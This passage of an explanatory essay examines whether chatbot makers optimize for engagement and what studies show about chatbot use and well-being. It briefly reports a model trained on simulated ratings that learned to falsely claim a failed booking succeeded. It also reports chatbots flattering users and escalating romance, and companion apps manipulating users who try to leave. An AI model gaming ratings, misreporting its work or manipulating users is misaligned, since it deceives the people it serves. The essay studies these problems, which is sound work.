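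The Post also reports that in spring 2025 xAI gave the team that shapes Grok's responses an unexpected waiver, in which they had to agree to work with obscene material. Over the following months, while training Grok for sexual conversations, the team encountered a stream of sexual audio, including users' conversations with Grok. Knobloch explains in *Media report* that the Post relied on documents and half a dozen former employees. Dodds writes in The Independent that xAI also allegedly weakened its safeguards against sexual material and ignored employees' warnings.

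This is the strongest evidence that any of these companies deliberately changed what its chatbot would talk about while pushing for more use. It doesn't show that xAI used active seconds as a training reward or compared them to choose between versions of Grok. The waiver may also have come before Musk's campaign for the metric. Both could have followed from his wish to make Grok popular, in which case the metric would have measured the strategy's success but not caused the strategy. Sherwood News wrote that Musk had wanted Grok to be "less woke and more popular" earlier in 2025, and that this led Grok to post antisemitic remarks.

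Published user counts for Grok have grown, but they don't include active seconds. Sherwood News cites a New York Times figure of 64 million monthly users in 2025. According to Chowdhry's *SpaceX*, xAI's parent company SpaceX gave about 117 million for March 2026 in the filing for its stock market listing, or about 21% of X's 550 million users. The two Grok figures may not be comparable, because the filing counts people who use Grok's features within X, and tapping a button under a post takes much less commitment than opening a chatbot.

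Grok and X subscriptions brought in about $365 million in 2025, and only about 1.9 million users paid for premium products. Even if all of them used Grok, they would make up less than 2% of its monthly users. Subscriptions and the ads on X both give Musk's companies a reason to keep people using their products, but neither requires xAI to judge Grok by how much time people spend on it.

### Anthropic's claims about engagement

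Anthropic's written position on engagement goes further than OpenAI's. In January 2026 the company published a new constitution for Claude, which describes how it wants the model to behave. The constitution tells Claude to avoid flattery and not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's real interest. It says people should return to Claude only as they would to a trusted person, because it adds something to their lives.

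In February, Anthropic announced that it would keep Claude free of ads. It argued that ads would give it a reason to increase the time people spend with Claude and how often they return, and that the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic is wary of both measures, while OpenAI, in its statements, rejects time spent but accepts return visits as a sign of usefulness.

Anthropic also says that it uses the constitution in training, for instance to generate example conversations and rank possible answers. Its position on engagement therefore applies to the reward and the training data, the first two of the four routes, whereas OpenAI's August 2025 post mainly covers how the company judges its product. But the constitution sets rules for Claude, and Anthropic's managers could still choose the release candidate with the best retention or give a team a target for daily users. The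 February post doesn't rule this out either. It describes an incentive that ads would create, but a company without ads can still want people to return.

Anthropic sells subscriptions, so it has the same reason as OpenAI to care whether consumers come back. Its stock market filing reports net revenue retention of about 900%, but that doesn't measure how often consumers return. Sensor Tower's 14-day retention figure of 16% is an average across Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and other rivals, so it doesn't show Claude's own rate.

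Outsiders can verify parts of Anthropic's position by checking whether Claude carries ads, reading the constitution, and testing whether Claude flatters people or tries to prolong conversations. Good results would show that Claude behaves as Anthropic intends, but not which metrics Anthropic used to develop it. A lab could select for retention and still produce a model that passes these tests, especially if its subscribers dislike flattery. To rule that out, an outsider would need to see Anthropic's training rewards and the results it used to choose between candidate models.

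### What business customers change

Anthropic and Microsoft also sell to businesses, and a vendor that depends on business customers has less reason to prolong conversations than one that sells ads. A company that buys AI for its staff wants finished work, pays wages for every minute an employee spends chatting, and can compare the bill with what it got. At Microsoft, the segment that includes cloud computing and office software earned $76.8 billion of the company's $92.3 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Daily Upside, while Devices and Consumer earned the remaining $15.5 billion.

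When businesses pay a fixed price per employee, wasted messages cost the vendor money, as they do with consumer subscriptions. Under usage-based billing, which Microsoft is expanding, the vendor earns more when customers use more. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Copilot customers using credits this way grew by more than 75% in the quarter. Nadella says that such spending is "tied directly to the value these agents deliver," which holds if customers notice waste. Suppose a good agent finishes a job with 100 credits, while a poor one fails twice and finishes on the third try, using 300. The vendor earns three times as much from the poor agent until the customer complains or switches.

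Business revenue is also weak evidence of how a company tunes its consumer chatbot. Google sells Gemini to nearly 90% of the Fortune 100 and still reports the consumer app's monthly users to investors every quarter. A lab can offer businesses and consumers different versions of a model, or tune a shared model partly on consumers' ratings. A shared model might then compliment business customers' work because users of the free app liked compliments.

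The table compares the five companies. An empty cell means that no public evidence was found.

| Company | Publicly reported metric | Stated aim | Independent evidence of the metric's use in tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 billion monthly Gemini users (October 2026); daily users tripled in a year (July 2026) | | |
| Meta | More than 10 million Muse users, about 25% of them daily (October 2026) | Scale Muse, grow revenue and cut computing costs (October 2026) | Leaked guidelines for training chatbots to write first name retention as an aim (2025, Engadget); Meta's own papers give more detail on other chatbots |
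| Microsoft | Copilot's daily users up nearly 50% and satisfaction up nearly 20% in a quarter (October 2026) | A higher rate of successful sessions (April 2025) | |
| xAI | About 117 million monthly Grok users (March 2026) | | Musk championed active seconds while staff trained Grok for sexual conversations; no proof that seconds were a reward (February 2026, The Washington Post) |
| Anthropic | Net revenue retention of about 900%, which measures spending (stock market filing) | No engagement or reliance against the user's interest (January 2026) | |

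## Does more use mean that users are better off?

Most of the figures these companies publish measure use, and an increase in use doesn't show whether users are better off. OpenAI argues that the two are linked because people come back to what is useful.

The argument has some support, because people do stop using chatbots. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 had stopped using the app, and those who still used it presumably got something out of it.

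Some people return to a chatbot that is harming them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. They also write that in the spring and summer of 2025 some users returned every day, for many hours, to a chatbot that agreed with whatever they believed. These cases don't show how common such harm is among hundreds of millions of users, but they show that returning to a chatbot doesn't prove that a user benefits from it.

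### Potato chips and salad

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, work out mathematically when more use doesn't mean more benefit. Their example is a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest might have been glad of more. Even a well-meaning host can't tell these cases apart by looking only at how much people eat. The platform in their model likewise aims only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it infers what they want from what they do.

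In their model, a person goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and two selves decide whether to continue. The impulsive self reacts first. If the latest item appeals to it, the person moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides, and the model treats its wishes as what the person really wants. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self.
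- W is the value of whatever else the person could do with that time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness."

At first the person gains v − W from each item, and this lasts until the considered self has had enough, after 1/(1 − q) items on average. Impulse may then keep the person there for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs W in lost time and brings nothing. Adding the two phases gives

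items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, the considered self stays away and both figures are zero. Here is what happens with invented numbers, when v is 2 and W is 1:

| | q | p | Items per visit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
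| Very moreish | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A company that measures the length of visits would welcome both the second row and the fourth, since use at least nearly doubles in each, but the user's benefit doubles in one and falls by four-fifths in the other. The last row shows what Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey," in which use climbs steadily until the person suddenly quits.

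Moreishness isn't always bad, because the same quality can make an item both harder to put down and more valuable. Suppose a chatbot's warmth does both, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. With q still at 0.8, raising p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the visit from 5 items to 6 and increases the net benefit from 5 to 6. As p rises further, the visit keeps getting longer but the benefit falls, reaching zero at almost 14 items. Because use rises throughout, usage figures alone can't be used to tell where the benefit began to fall.

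Kleinberg and colleagues had social media in mind. A chatbot's user normally has to type something to get the next response, which makes it easier to stop than on a video feed. An answer that ends in a question or a teaser makes stopping harder.

### What the model implies about coming back

In this model, people decide deliberately whether to visit, but impulse can prolong the visit. This supports OpenAI's preference for return visits over time spent, because if people choose deliberately whether to open ChatGPT, those who open it expect to gain from it.

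Even so, a return visit shows only that the user expects some benefit above zero. Between the first and fourth rows of the table, the benefit drops from 5 to 1, and the person keeps coming back. Real users with better things to do would leave earlier, so a company would see some decline in retention before the benefit reached zero, but the decline would still come late.

The model also assumes that people can accurately estimate what a visit will be worth to them. Habit undermines this assumption because someone who opens an app without thinking is acting on impulse, not on an estimate. Flattery undermines it too. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments gave higher ratings to flattering advice that made them less willing to repair a relationship, and a person who overrates past visits will overrate the next one.

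Loneliness lowers W, the value of the person's time elsewhere. In the last row of the table, the person quits because that value is 1. If it were only 0.5, the same chatbot would bring a net benefit of about 4.7, and the person would return. Given the alternatives, that person is better off with the chatbot than without it. But if hours with the chatbot gradually wear away friendships, W falls, and each visit seems more worthwhile as the person's life gets worse. The basic model leaves out such effects because it doesn't let past use change the value of later use, and it would take data to find out whether they occur.

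### Chai's test of length against return

In a 2023 experiment at Chai Research, Irvine and colleagues compared different objectives for a chatbot. Users of Chai's app talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The experiment used small models that are now outdated, but companies seldom publish tests of this kind.

The team built three reward models to pick each reply from four candidates. One predicted whether the user would carry on talking. Another predicted whether the user would accept the reply instead of pressing the button for a new one, and a third predicted whether both would happen. Each served a separate group of new users for 30 days, and a further group had no reward model. Chai's retention tests used groups of at least 10,000 people. The changes below are relative to the group without a reward model:

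| Replies chosen so that the user | Messages per conversation | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| doesn't ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| does both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

If 10 in 100 users would normally have been active on day 30 (an invented figure), the first reward model would have raised that to about 11.2 and the second to about 12.5. Choosing replies that people accepted brought back roughly twice as many extra users as the first model did, while conversations hardly got longer. The margin of error on each retention figure was about 4.5 points, so the third reward model's lead over the second could be due to chance.

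Fewer rejected replies can't by themselves explain why the second did so much better than the first, because requests for a new reply fell by about 8% in all three groups.

The experiment supports OpenAI in one respect, because it shows that a company can raise return visits considerably without keeping people in conversation longer. But rewarding continued conversation also raised retention, so a team that looked only at return visits would have approved it. Irvine and colleagues treat both continued conversation and return visits as signs that people find the chatbot captivating. They didn't measure whether anyone was better off, and their users had come for entertainment.

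Long conversations and frequent ones don't always go together. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, a 2024 study of an older chatbot, Zo, found that the tenth of users with the longest sessions had fewer sessions than average, and that the tenth with the most sessions had shorter ones. These are correlations, so they don't show that a long conversation makes people less likely to return.

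### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The best-known experiment on ChatGPT and well-being is a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) covers 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They filled in questionnaires on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use that has bad consequences). Participants received $100 for finishing, and more than 1,500 others who signed up didn't finish.

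The researchers randomized two things. Each person got text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice that was more expressive and responsive. Each person also got daily prompts on personal topics, daily prompts on impersonal ones, or a free choice of topic. The version people were given changed how long they talked:

| Version | Minutes per day |
|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 |

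A more engaging design therefore raised time spent by about 40% compared with text, but didn't lead to worse outcomes. Among people who spent the same amount of time, users of either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent at the end of the study than text users. The differences were at most about a tenth of a point on scales of 1 to 4 or 1 to 5, and they shrank or disappeared among heavy users. But heavy users of the neutral voice had less contact with others and more problematic use than heavy users of text.

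These comparisons are less reliable than randomization would normally make them, because they hold usage time constant even though the voice affected usage time. People who type to ChatGPT for ten minutes a day may differ from people who talk to an engaging voice for ten minutes a day, so comparing them brings back some of the bias that random assignment was meant to remove.

The finding that drew most attention was about the amount of use, which the researchers didn't randomize. People who spent more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores (taken at the end of the first week for dependence and problematic use). Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that those with the worst outcomes "were simply those who used ChatGPT the most." That is an accurate description,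 but it doesn't show that use caused the outcomes. For example, a participant whose relationship ended in the second week would be lonelier by the fourth and would probably also have talked to ChatGPT more. Adjusting for loneliness on day one wouldn't account for this, because the breakup happened later.

The trial had no group without a chatbot. Over the month, participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

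The trial is weak evidence about return visits because everyone had to come back every day to qualify for the money. Only the extra minutes were voluntary, and there were few of them. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user just under 28, far less than the many hours spent by the people in the newspaper reports.

### Evidence that chatbots help

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot every day for a week. They were about 0.2 standard deviations less lonely after each day's session than before it, which researchers usually consider a small effect. Loneliness also fell over the week in a comparison group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring, but on most days it was lower among those who had just talked to the chatbot. The participants had expected the chatbot to help less than it did, contrary to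 the worry that people overrate chatbots.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomized trial of a chatbot built for therapy. Among American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, symptoms improved significantly more with the chatbot than on a waiting list.

Both results make it plausible that many people return to chatbots because chatbots help them. But they concern limited use over a short period or a product designed as treatment. Evidence that a daily session helps doesn't show that a second hour would also help, and a company that tries to increase use is assuming that it would.

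### Most users and the heaviest ones

OpenAI has also looked at how people use ChatGPT outside paid studies. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a language model to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as pet names or a user seeking support. The lead authors work at OpenAI. The analysis covered only English conversations and focused on people whose use of ChatGPT's voice mode ranked among the top 1,000 on at least one day.

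Even in this group, most people rarely or never showed a given sign. The signs were common only among the top tenth, and a few users showed them in more than half of their conversations. Over time, most people's emotional use stayed level or declined, while a small minority's grew. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or events in those users' lives caused the growth. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority of both heavy and ordinary users regarded ChatGPT as a friend.

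The four-week trial is consistent with this. When Phang and colleagues divided its participants into tenths by time spent, the heaviest users' contact with others had clearly declined and their dependence had clearly increased. People in the top tenth had most often been assigned the engaging voice with a free choice of topic, which is probably the closest of the nine conditions to a companion.

The heaviest user in the trial spent about five times as many minutes as the average participant, and so would count about five times as much in a measure of total time, but the same in a count of daily users. If harm is concentrated among heavy users, a lab that optimizes for total time gives the most weight to the people most at risk, and can raise its figure by keeping them longer. Longer sessions don't raise the number of daily users, but a lab can raise that number by turning weekly users into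 daily ones, whether or not they benefit.

How far the results on companion chatbots apply to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude depends on how people use those assistants. Fang and colleagues cite an estimate that people spend about four times as long with companion chatbots as with professional ones such as ChatGPT. Moore and colleagues report that Anthropic classed 2.9% of conversations with Claude as emotional, a category that includes advice and companionship. A study of Character.AI has little relevance to someone who wants a spreadsheet formula. But even 3% of conversations is a large number at the scale of these products, and people may use the same model for both practical tasks and companionship.

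### A year on Character.AI

Studies of companion apps find weaker links between use and well-being than the public debate suggests. *Chatbot Companionship*, a 2024 survey study, found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness. Longer sessions were associated with more problematic use, which was itself associated with loneliness. But one of the two groups with the most problematic use consisted of lonely people who used their chatbots only moderately, so time spent isn't a reliable way to identify users in trouble. Heavier users also had smaller social networks, but they may have turned to a chatbot because they had few friends.

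To get better evidence of cause and effect, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI about their use and well-being, then surveyed the same people again an average of 12 months later. They measured how intensively people used chatbots, how much they used them for companionship, and how much they confided in them.

Heavy use at the start predicted lower well-being a year later only indirectly. Heavy users at the start tended to remain heavy users, and heavy users at the end reported somewhat lower well-being. Multiplying these two associations gives the size of the indirect link, which was −0.02 or −0.03 for all three measures. A person whose use was one standard deviation more intensive at the start would score about 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being through this link. On a question such as life satisfaction, that would be roughly a twentieth of a point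 on a scale where most answers fall within a couple of points of the average.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether chatbots displace friends, which would lower W in Kleinberg's model. People who used chatbots more intensively tended to spend less time with others in person (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others tended to have higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying these two figures again gives about −0.02. After the researchers controlled for time with people, the direct link between use and well-being was not statistically significant.

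The pattern is consistent with displacement, but also with other explanations. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, along with well-being and current use. Someone who became depressed during the year might see fewer friends and chat more as a result. Someone else might always have seen few people, which the first survey would not have recorded. All the answers are self-reported, and 63% of the original participants didn't take part again, with the most intensive users especially likely to drop out. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction, but it can't fully replace the missing answers.

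People who used chatbots more intensively at the start had nearly twice the odds of still using them a year later. Those who used them mainly for companionship, or who confided in them more, were no more likely than others to stay. A company that studies the users who stay is therefore studying its most intensive users, whose well-being in this sample was, if anything, slightly lower.

### Nineteen people who came to harm

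Moore and colleagues studied the chat logs of a far more extreme group, 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Many belonged to a support group, and all the logs showed signs of delusional thinking. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. The median conversation had 14 messages but the average was about 82, so a minority of very long conversations make up much of the material.

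A language model labeled each message for features such as flattery or a claim by the chatbot to be conscious. The researchers then estimated how much longer a conversation continued after each kind of message. After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, conversations continued more than twice as long as after other messages. They also tended to last longer when the chatbot claimed to have feelings or told users that their ideas were very significant.

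The researchers think such behavior may lead to excessive use, and they contrast this with the companies' claims that they don't optimize for time spent. The correlation can't show whether the behavior causes excessive use or whether the companies optimize for time. Romance may keep people talking, or, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge, people already deep in a long conversation may turn romantic. If romantic conversations are simply longer, any message in them will tend to have more conversation after it, whether or not that message is romantic. Users also often expressed romantic interest first, and the chatbot was then 7.4 times as likely to do the same within the next three messages. A model that had learned to please people one answer at a time could do this without any reward for longer conversations.

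Everyone in the sample came to harm, so it can't show how often a romantic or flattering chatbot harms its users. It does show that some of a chatbot's longest conversations can be among the worst for the user. In Kleinberg's model, these are visits with a very high p.

Moore and colleagues cite research in which companion apps used emotionally manipulative tactics when users tried to end a conversation. Because those users had already decided to leave, any minutes the apps gained this way are poor evidence of value, even though they count toward time spent like any others.

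### Returning for want of anything better

In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general assistants for emotional support at least once a week, and asked why they kept coming back. Eight also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with ordinary tasks such as work or school assignments and drifted into personal matters. One couldn't remember how it had begun, and noticed the shift only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

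These users said the chatbot was available at any hour, cost little, didn't judge them and helped them put feelings into words. They also worried about depending on it and about hearing only their own side of a story, but many kept using it. One had given up therapy because of the cost. Another said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through, but I don't."

The study interviewed only 18 people, all recruited because they already used chatbots this way, so it can't show how typical their experiences are. Its title also presupposes that companies optimize these assistants for engagement, which the interviews can't establish because the participants saw only the finished product. But the interviews do show why people return, which usage figures leave out. Someone who returns to ChatGPT because it gives the best advice available counts the same as someone who returns because a therapist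 charges $200 a session. Both may be better off for the visit, but the second person might benefit far more from a cheaper therapist than from a better chatbot. If they found one and stopped using ChatGPT, the company would record a lost user.

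## Can task completion or healthy use be measured instead?

A lab has to find out what happened to returning users to tell whether the chatbot helped them or they simply had nowhere better to go. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was improving how it measures "real-world usefulness over the long term," but didn't describe the measure. It has since published two things that come close to such a measure: a classifier that estimates whether users are satisfied, and counts of users who show signs of distress or dependence on ChatGPT.

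### Four ways to tell whether a task got done

To find out whether a chatbot fixed a user's spreadsheet formula, a lab can look at what the user writes next, have a language model judge the conversation, ask the user later, or check the formula directly.

| Method | When the result arrives | Main cost | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's next message | Within minutes, if there is one | Very little | Sound so confident that the user says thanks |
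| Classifier that judges the conversation | The same day | Computing for every conversation | Write in the style the classifier prefers |
| Follow-up question | Days or weeks later | Users' patience | Charm users, who then answer kindly |
| Checkable result | When the action finishes | A separate check for each kind of task | Meet the letter of the check |

The user's next message is the easiest evidence of task completion to collect, but often there isn't one. A user might close the app because they got the right spreadsheet formula or because they gave up. A classifier that rates the whole conversation, as Microsoft's does for Copilot sessions, doesn't need another message, but it can only estimate whether the formula worked because it has no access to the spreadsheet.

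A week later, the user knows whether the chatbot's help worked, so a follow-up question at that point can get a better-informed answer. But the people who reply may not be representative. Suppose 70% of users got what they came for, and 6% of them answer the question, compared with 3% of everyone else. The survey will show a success rate of 82%. This matters less if the lab only wants to compare two versions of a model, provided that both leave people equally willing to reply.

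A checkable result is the strongest evidence of task completion, but only some tasks produce one. OpenAI's August post gives three examples of what an agent can do: book a doctor's appointment, summarize an inbox and plan a birthday party. The clinic's calendar shows whether the appointment was booked. A lab could check the summary for missing emails, though it would have to decide which emails mattered. No record shows whether the party plan was good.

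Task completion also has to be checked against evidence from outside the conversation. When Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' ratings, it learned to claim that a failed booking had gone through. Those users were satisfied, so a thank-you, a thumbs-up or a same-day survey would have recorded a completed task. For a clinic appointment, the clinic's calendar would show that the booking was missing, but checking it would not catch an agent that booked the first free slot with the wrong specialist.

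### OpenAI's satisfaction classifier

The best-documented attempt to judge ordinary conversations is the "interaction quality" classifier in OpenAI's 2025 paper on how people use ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues randomly selected one user message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, removed personal details, and gave each message to GPT-5 with up to ten earlier messages and the next two. GPT-5 labeled the exchange good, bad or unknown, depending on whether the user's next message expressed satisfaction. The researchers published the prompts for their other classifiers but kept this one secret.

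The classifier therefore estimates the satisfaction that users express in words, which is not a close measure of task completion. To validate it, three annotators labeled 149 messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Because answers are long and can take an expert to assess, the annotators saw what the user wrote before and after but not the chatbot's answer, so they did not check whether it was right.

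The classifier's agreement with the annotators on satisfaction was very low, at 0.14, with a margin of error from 0.01 to 0.27. The same approach did much better on other questions, with agreement of 0.83 on whether a message concerned work and 0.74 on whether the user was asking for information, requesting a task or expressing something. Language models can label chat messages well, so the difficulty is specific to satisfaction. Chatterji and colleagues also think the low agreement mostly reflects how hard satisfaction is to infer from text, so they kept the classifier.

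The paper also compares the classifier's labels with users' own ratings, using roughly 60,000 answers that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and a further message. After a thumbs-up, a good label was 9.5 times as likely as a bad one. After a thumbs-down, the two were about equally likely, so among the answers it labeled good or bad, the classifier missed about half of the failures that users reported.

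The classifier's "bad" labels are even less reliable than that suggests, because 86% of ratings are thumbs-up. If the classifier assigns a label, good or bad, equally often after either rating, it would label about 150 of every 1,000 rated answers as bad, and more than half of those would have received a thumbs-up.

The results also differ by topic, which is a problem for using them as a success metric. Self-expression, which covers small talk, personal reflection and role-play, had more than seven good exchanges for every bad one. Technical help had 2.7, and requests for images and other media had 1.7. Users notice when code fails to run and say so, but failures in small talk are rarely visible.

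A lab could raise the overall ratio by attracting more small talk. If 10% of all labeled messages shifted from technical help to self-expression, the share of good labels would rise by about 1.5 percentage points even though no answers had improved. Comparing two models within each topic would avoid this problem.

ChatGPT's ratio rose from about three in late 2024 to more than four by July 2025. Better answers or more agreeable ones could explain the rise, since users thank a chatbot for both. A change of topics probably doesn't explain it, because media requests, which score worst, also became more common.

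### Messages with nothing to complete

For some messages, task completion has no clear meaning. Chatterji and colleagues divided users' messages into asking (49%), doing (40%) and expressing (11%). In doing messages, the user wants ChatGPT to produce something, such as an email or a piece of code, so a lab can at least examine the output. In asking messages, the user seeks information or advice, often for a decision they make elsewhere. Expressing messages do neither. For example, a user who writes that they had an awesome day hasn't given ChatGPT a task to complete.

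Use shifted away from tasks between July 2024 and late June 2025. The share of messages classed as "doing" fell from nearly half to 34.6%, while "expressing" grew from just under 8% to 13.8%.

OpenAI now updates these figures through Signals, a public dataset on the use of individual ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI's economists stress the growth of practical use. *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to have ChatGPT do something at work as outside work, where asking remains the largest category. But work is the smaller part of consumer use. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that its share of requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2%.

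The work share also varies widely by plan. *Ako Slováci používajú umelú inteligenciu?*, a Slovak blog post by Mikolaj based on Signals, puts it at 24.7% for free accounts, 50.8% for Plus and 68.1% for Pro in September 2026. Task completion would therefore be a much better metric for OpenAI's subscribers than for the free users who see its ads. Mikolaj also calculates that "expressing" made up 29.4% of Slovak messages that month and "doing" about 28%. If this one blogger's estimate for one small country is right, messages with nothing to complete slightly outnumber tasks there.

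Signals doesn't report how many tasks people finish. OpenAI (2026) lists four areas for it: adoption over time, regional differences, use at work and use outside work. The company could add results from its satisfaction classifier, but the classifier's validation gives it good reason to hesitate.

Even the simpler labels can produce different figures in different reports. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* notes that the share of messages seeking information in mid-2025 was 24% in the 2025 paper but 18.3% in Signals. Both used the same classifier prompts, and OpenAI hasn't explained the gap. If a completion rate moved by six points between two reports, outsiders would need to rule out a change in sampling before attributing the difference to the model.

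### Counting distress and reliance

A lab can also look for signs of unhealthy use, which is often easier than proving that use is healthy. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the most detailed figures from any lab discussed here, covering psychosis, mania, suicide and heightened attachment. It estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share show signs of heightened attachment. Platformer calculates that each 0.15% represents 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users.

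To make such counts, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing worrying conversations. The guide for emotional reliance distinguishes healthy engagement from use that shows exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. This is the closest OpenAI has come to defining unhealthy engagement, and it is based on how use affects the rest of a person's life rather than on minutes spent.

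The counts are rough, as OpenAI acknowledges. It has to accept some false alarms in order to find enough of the real cases. If a classifier catches a share s of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of everyone else, then

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

If OpenAI's classifier catches 80% of unusually attached users and raises no false alarms, the 0.15% of users it flags would imply a true share of about 0.19%, or 1.5 million people. If it also wrongly flags one user in 1,000, the true share would be only 0.06%, or 500,000 people. Even a low false-alarm rate can therefore change the estimate threefold.

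OpenAI also measures how well ChatGPT responds to these users. For an October 2025 update to GPT-5, it used automated graders to check answers to difficult test conversations, estimated the change in live use, and had clinicians rate answers themselves. The decreases in the automated column below are calculated from OpenAI's scores.

| Type of conversation | Fall in non-compliant answers, automated test | Estimated fall in live use | Fall in undesired answers, clinicians |
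|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 89% (from 73% to 8%) | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | About 80% | 42% |

All three methods found an improvement, but the clinicians found the smallest one each time. They compared the update with GPT-4o, while the other columns compare it with an earlier GPT-5. That should have made the clinicians' figures larger, because OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further 65% reduction would bring the total reduction since GPT-4o to about 74%, nearly twice the clinicians' 39%.

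Differences between the conversations may explain part of the gap. It probably also exists because OpenAI uses its guides both to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high automated score partly shows that GPT-5 has learned the guide. Clinicians use their own judgment, but that is an imperfect standard too. They agreed with one another on 71–77% of answers, while two people guessing between "desirable" and "undesirable" would agree half the time.

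A response can score well on reliance and still encourage the user to keep talking. In OpenAI's example of a good response, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT tells them that they deserve connection with others, then asks what makes conversations with it feel easier or better. The question may help the user reflect, but it also invites another message.

OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. This would make both guardrail metrics of a sort, but the announcement doesn't include a score that would stop a release.

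The break reminders are a guardrail in the product rather than the model. During long sessions, OpenAI uses a pop-up to tell users that they have been chatting a while and ask whether it is a good time for a break. The two buttons in its example are "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful." A user who wants to stop has to click "This was helpful," which could refer to the chat or the reminder, so those clicks would be a poor measure of satisfaction. OpenAI could learn much more by showing the reminder to a random half of users with long sessions and asking both halves a week later about, for example, their sleep.

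Outsiders can test how models answer, though they can't count distressed users. DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kran and colleagues, gives each model 660 prompts and uses other language models to grade the answers for six kinds of manipulative behavior. One is "user retention," meaning attempts to make the user feel that the chatbot is a friend. Grading single answers can catch a chatbot that claims to be lonely without the user, but not one that draws a person in over weeks.

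### Asking people later

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want labs to measure those longer-term effects and eventually train on them. They argue that every major provider should offer at least one opt-in mode optimized for users' long-term well-being, for advice on relationships, habits and hard decisions. They consider users' immediate preferences a reasonable objective for coding or summaries.

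One example is a user who keeps asking whether a romantic interest is really interested. "They're probably just busy" is a kind answer and may even be right. But hearing it every few days for two months can delay an honest look at the situation, even though each answer on its own would get a good rating.

One proposal is to ask volunteers, days or weeks after they use a chatbot, about regret, clarity and progress toward their own goals. Labs would first use the replies to evaluate models, then use them for training once researchers had validated them. Larger studies could use questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

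Like return visits, delayed replies are hard to trace to a single answer. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first scores single answers for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider the other person's view. The second uses a model to predict from an unfinished conversation how it will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by what users later said about them.

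The prediction model has an attractive property if the lab rewards changes in its forecast:

reward for an answer = predicted outcome after it − predicted outcome before it

Over a conversation, these rewards add up to the final forecast minus the first one. If the forecast rises from 0.4 to 0.7 and then falls to 0.5, the rewards are +0.3 and −0.2, for a total of 0.1. Adding messages doesn't in itself increase the total, whereas it would if the chatbot were rewarded for the length of the conversation. The method, a simple case of potential-based shaping, can't correct a bad forecast. Anderson and colleagues stress that someone still has to decide what a good outcome is.

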